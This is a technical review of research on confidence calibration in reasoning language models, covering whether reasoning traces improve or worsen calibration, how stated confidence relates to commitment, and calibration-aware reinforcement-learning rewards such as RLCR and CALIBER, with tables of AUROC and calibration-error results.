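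Their conclusion that the model has no hidden confidence to draw on is too strong. Even without a trace, its ratings on factual questions were better than guessing, and first-token probabilities and probes can detect many recall errors in other models before any reasoning. A model may contain information about its uncertainty but express it poorly until it has written out some alternatives. The prompt also included an instruction to keep reevaluating confidence during reasoning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of considering alternatives from that of reflecting on confidence.

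### Whether more reasoning keeps helping

Yoon and colleagues did separate the two. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions of the same models. Telling models to reason about their confidence helped only a little, but removing explored alternatives and backtracking from the traces made calibration significantly worse. This supports the comparison with sampling.

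The reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is somewhat uncertain because the paper lists identical results for two reasoning models. The other results still show an advantage for reasoning models on factual questions. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but its confidence ratings had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a much lower calibration error than Qwen2.5 (0.042 against 0.129) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 against 0.769).

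Results for mathematics were less consistent. On SuperGPQA's mathematics questions, AUROC was higher for R1-Distill-Qwen than for Qwen2.5 (0.677 against 0.621) but lower for GLM-Z1 than for its counterpart (0.633 against 0.681). Yoon and colleagues attribute such reversals to the multiple-choice format. The ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when their result was among the options. When it wasn't, which indicated an error, they picked the closest option and gave 85%.

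Mei and colleagues appear to contradict these findings, since they write in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. They tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025, and these models often gave confidence levels above 85% for wrong answers. They studied depth by comparing low, medium and high reasoning effort in two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini.

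On average, more effort improved calibration. On GPQA's science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more. The models became more confident in wrong answers about facts they probably didn't know.

Mei and colleagues' results conflict with Podolak and Verma's partly because the two studies had different starting points. Podolak and Verma started with no reasoning, and most of the benefit on factual questions came from about the first 200 tokens. Mei and colleagues started with a model that was already reasoning.

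The two studies also used different measures. Suppose a model is right on half of its answers and rates its confidence in every answer at 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its calibration error is 0.30. If more reasoning raises its confidence to 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, the AUROC rises to 1, but the calibration error also rises, to 0.45. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more overconfident while making its confidence ratings more informative.

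Mei and colleagues also had a fresh session read the trace and rate the answer again. In one example, the model had dated an artwork commission to 1961 instead of 1969, with 75% confidence. When asked to look for flaws, it identified the date as based on a guess and lowered its confidence to 20%. Averaged over three models, a neutral request for review slightly increased calibration error, while requests to find flaws reduced it, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse calibrated. A critical prompt can improve an overconfident model's calibration just by lowering all its ratings, so these results don't show that the review identified which answers were wrong.

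### Commitment and correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks whether a model's stated confidence estimates the chance that its answer is correct. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose either to show it to an imaginary user or to replace it with "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice before it gave its rating.

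Kumaran then measured how well the rating predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for the later choice − AUROC for correctness

Here the AUROC for the later choice is the chance that an answer the model kept had a higher rating than one it withdrew. The gap averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and was about as large in the four reasoning models as in the four others. For the probability of the answer tokens, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

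In the models without reasoning, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In the reasoning models, however, stated confidence did better in four of the seven available comparisons. This fits the evidence that a reasoning trace makes the answer tokens look certain.

Ratings can predict a model's choices better than they predict correctness, even if they measure only correctness. If a model withdraws every answer it rates below 0.6, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, however badly they predict correctness. To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the later choice (median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

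Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer. But a mistaken estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern. If a model overestimates its chance of being right about a fact, it will give a higher rating and keep its answer even when the answer is wrong. The experiment shows that the rating and the later choice have a common source, but it is harder to rule out that this source is a poor estimate of correctness.

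Activations in Gemma 4 31B support the idea of a common source. Probes read the model's hidden state just after it answered a factual multiple-choice question, before withdrawing the answer was mentioned. They had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later withdraw its answer and 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. Before the model answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. Kumaran also found a direction in the activations that was associated with stated confidence but not with token probability. Shifting the activations along this direction toward low confidence made the model withdraw more answers.

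### A reward for calibrated confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

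Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states after answering. A right answer earns 0.99 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.19 with a confidence of 0.1. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 0.9 and −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance of success p, so the model does best by stating that chance accurately. The average reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

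Small changes to the reward can remove the second property. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of 0. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, would earn −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

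Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA's questions that link two facts. The HotpotQA prompts included eight paragraphs, so this was a test of reading and linking facts, not of recalling them. During training, the researchers often removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs to give the model something to be uncertain about. The results were:

| Training | HotpotQA: share correct | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Mathematics: share correct | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: calibration error |
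|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after 500 worked examples | – | – | – | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 |

When the model was rewarded only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA equaled its share of wrong answers, which suggests that it rated nearly everything close to 100%. RLCR made the ratings informative with almost no loss of accuracy. In mathematics, ranking improved further when the model first studied 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analyzed the possible flaws in a solution. But that version was less accurate on other kinds of questions than the base model (43.8% versus 47.8%).

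In the model trained only for correctness, the probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above that of RLCR's ratings, but only 0.52 in mathematics, where the final number mostly repeats what the reasoning trace already states.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding such an analysis to the model trained only for correctness reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

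If a question has one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Separate targets before and after reasoning

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, trains a model to give one rating before reasoning and another after answering. The model attempts each training problem 32 times. Let s be the share of these attempts that succeed. The reward for one attempt is

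reward = c + f + [1 − (q₁ − s)²] + [1 − (q₂ − c)²]

where q₁ is the rating before reasoning, q₂ is the rating after answering, and f is 1 if the response has the required format. If 24 of the 32 attempts succeed, the target for q₁ is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for q₂ is 1 on the 24 successful attempts and 0 on the other eight.

The choice between c and s as the target matters more for the second rating, q₂, than for the first, q₁. For a fixed q₁, the average of (q₁ − c)² over all attempts is (q₁ − s)² + s(1 − s), which is lowest at q₁ = s, just as (q₁ − s)² is. Using s as the target for q₁ therefore mainly removes noise. But training q₂ toward s would reward the same confidence for right and wrong attempts at a problem, which would discourage the model from using information in its trace.

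Finlay and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the ratings given after answering on new problems of the same kind and on factual questions:

| Model size | Questions | Calibration error: correctness only / RLCR / CALIBER | AUROC: correctness only / RLCR / CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.211 / 0.092 / 0.028 | 0.502 / 0.753 / 0.806 |
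| 7B | TriviaQA | 0.317 / 0.161 / 0.082 | 0.674 / 0.814 / 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 0.789 / 0.546 / 0.296 | 0.627 / 0.655 / 0.669 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.162 / 0.029 / 0.022 | 0.528 / 0.807 / 0.797 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 0.418 / 0.144 / 0.111 | 0.509 / 0.808 / 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 0.942 / 0.437 / 0.399 | 0.506 / 0.670 / 0.673 |

With both methods, AUROC was at least as high on TriviaQA as in mathematics, although the training contained no factual questions of this kind. Calibration transferred less well. On SimpleQA, where the models got only about 5% of answers right, CALIBER's Brier scores were 0.163 and 0.214, worse than the roughly 0.05 that a constant confidence of 5% would have scored. CALIBER beat a constant confidence on mathematics and TriviaQA.

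CALIBER improves on RLCR mainly in calibration. Its AUROC was clearly higher in only two of the six rows. On TriviaQA, a competing method that trained the post-answer rating toward s had even higher AUROCs, at 0.840 for the smaller model and 0.868 for the larger one. Perhaps attempts at a factual question usually all succeed or all fail, in which case s is close to the correctness of each answer and using it loses much less.

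The ratings before reasoning were much less informative, especially in the larger model:

| Questions (30B model) | Outcome | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Right | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| Mathematics | Wrong | 0.912 | 0.646 |
| TriviaQA | Right | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Wrong | 0.885 | 0.525 |

The model's average confidence ratings before reasoning were only slightly different for questions it went on to get right and wrong, by 0.024 in mathematics and 0.014 on TriviaQA. Nearly all the separation appeared in the ratings given after the reasoning trace. The 7B model's rating before reasoning was more useful, with a difference of 0.159 in mathematics and 0.127 on TriviaQA.

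To test whether the pairing of ratings and targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. In the 7B model, swapping made little difference to calibration error in mathematics (0.028 matched, 0.024 swapped) but raised it from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA. In the 30B model, swapping raised the error on both, from 0.022 to 0.087 in mathematics and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA. Some of this could be due to the training schedule, since the paper describes 400 preliminary steps for the swapped version, while the 30B CALIBER model had 100.

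### Doubts expressed within a trace

A reasoning model also expresses confidence without being asked, by writing phrases such as "I'm not sure" in its trace. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this language matches internal measures of confidence. A language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this rating D with an internal confidence C:

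faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

The researchers used three versions of C. The first, the Recurrent Confidence Chain, carries uncertainty from earlier steps into later ones. The second uses the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token. For the third, they restarted the trace before a step, generated ten continuations and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

Decisive language was only loosely related to these measures. Across individual steps, its correlation was 0.45 with the token-based score, 0.21 with the Recurrent Confidence Chain and 0.16 with the consistency of the continuations. The three measures also differed on the same traces, so a model may not have a single internal confidence for its words to match.

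Reasoning training made models sound more hesitant without a matching change in their internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On the graduate-level questions of SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its token-based confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. In Qwen2.5 7B, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while token-based confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. Prompts that make ordinary models express their uncertainty more faithfully had almost no effect on reasoning models.

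The faithfulness score depends on how the researchers scaled each internal measure. They divided the token-based score by 8 and capped the result at 1, and a different divisor would have changed the gap between that score and the decisiveness of the model's words. When the words and an internal measure disagree, the words can be closer to the model's actual accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 11% of answers right. The average decisiveness of its words was 0.55, while the Recurrent Confidence Chain, an internal measure, gave 0.82.

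The language didn't reliably indicate accuracy either. QwQ sounded less decisive on legal questions (82% correct) than on SuperGPQA (47% correct). Gani and colleagues did not test simple factual recall, so it is unclear whether a "maybe" written while recalling a name matches internal confidence better than one written during a long calculation.
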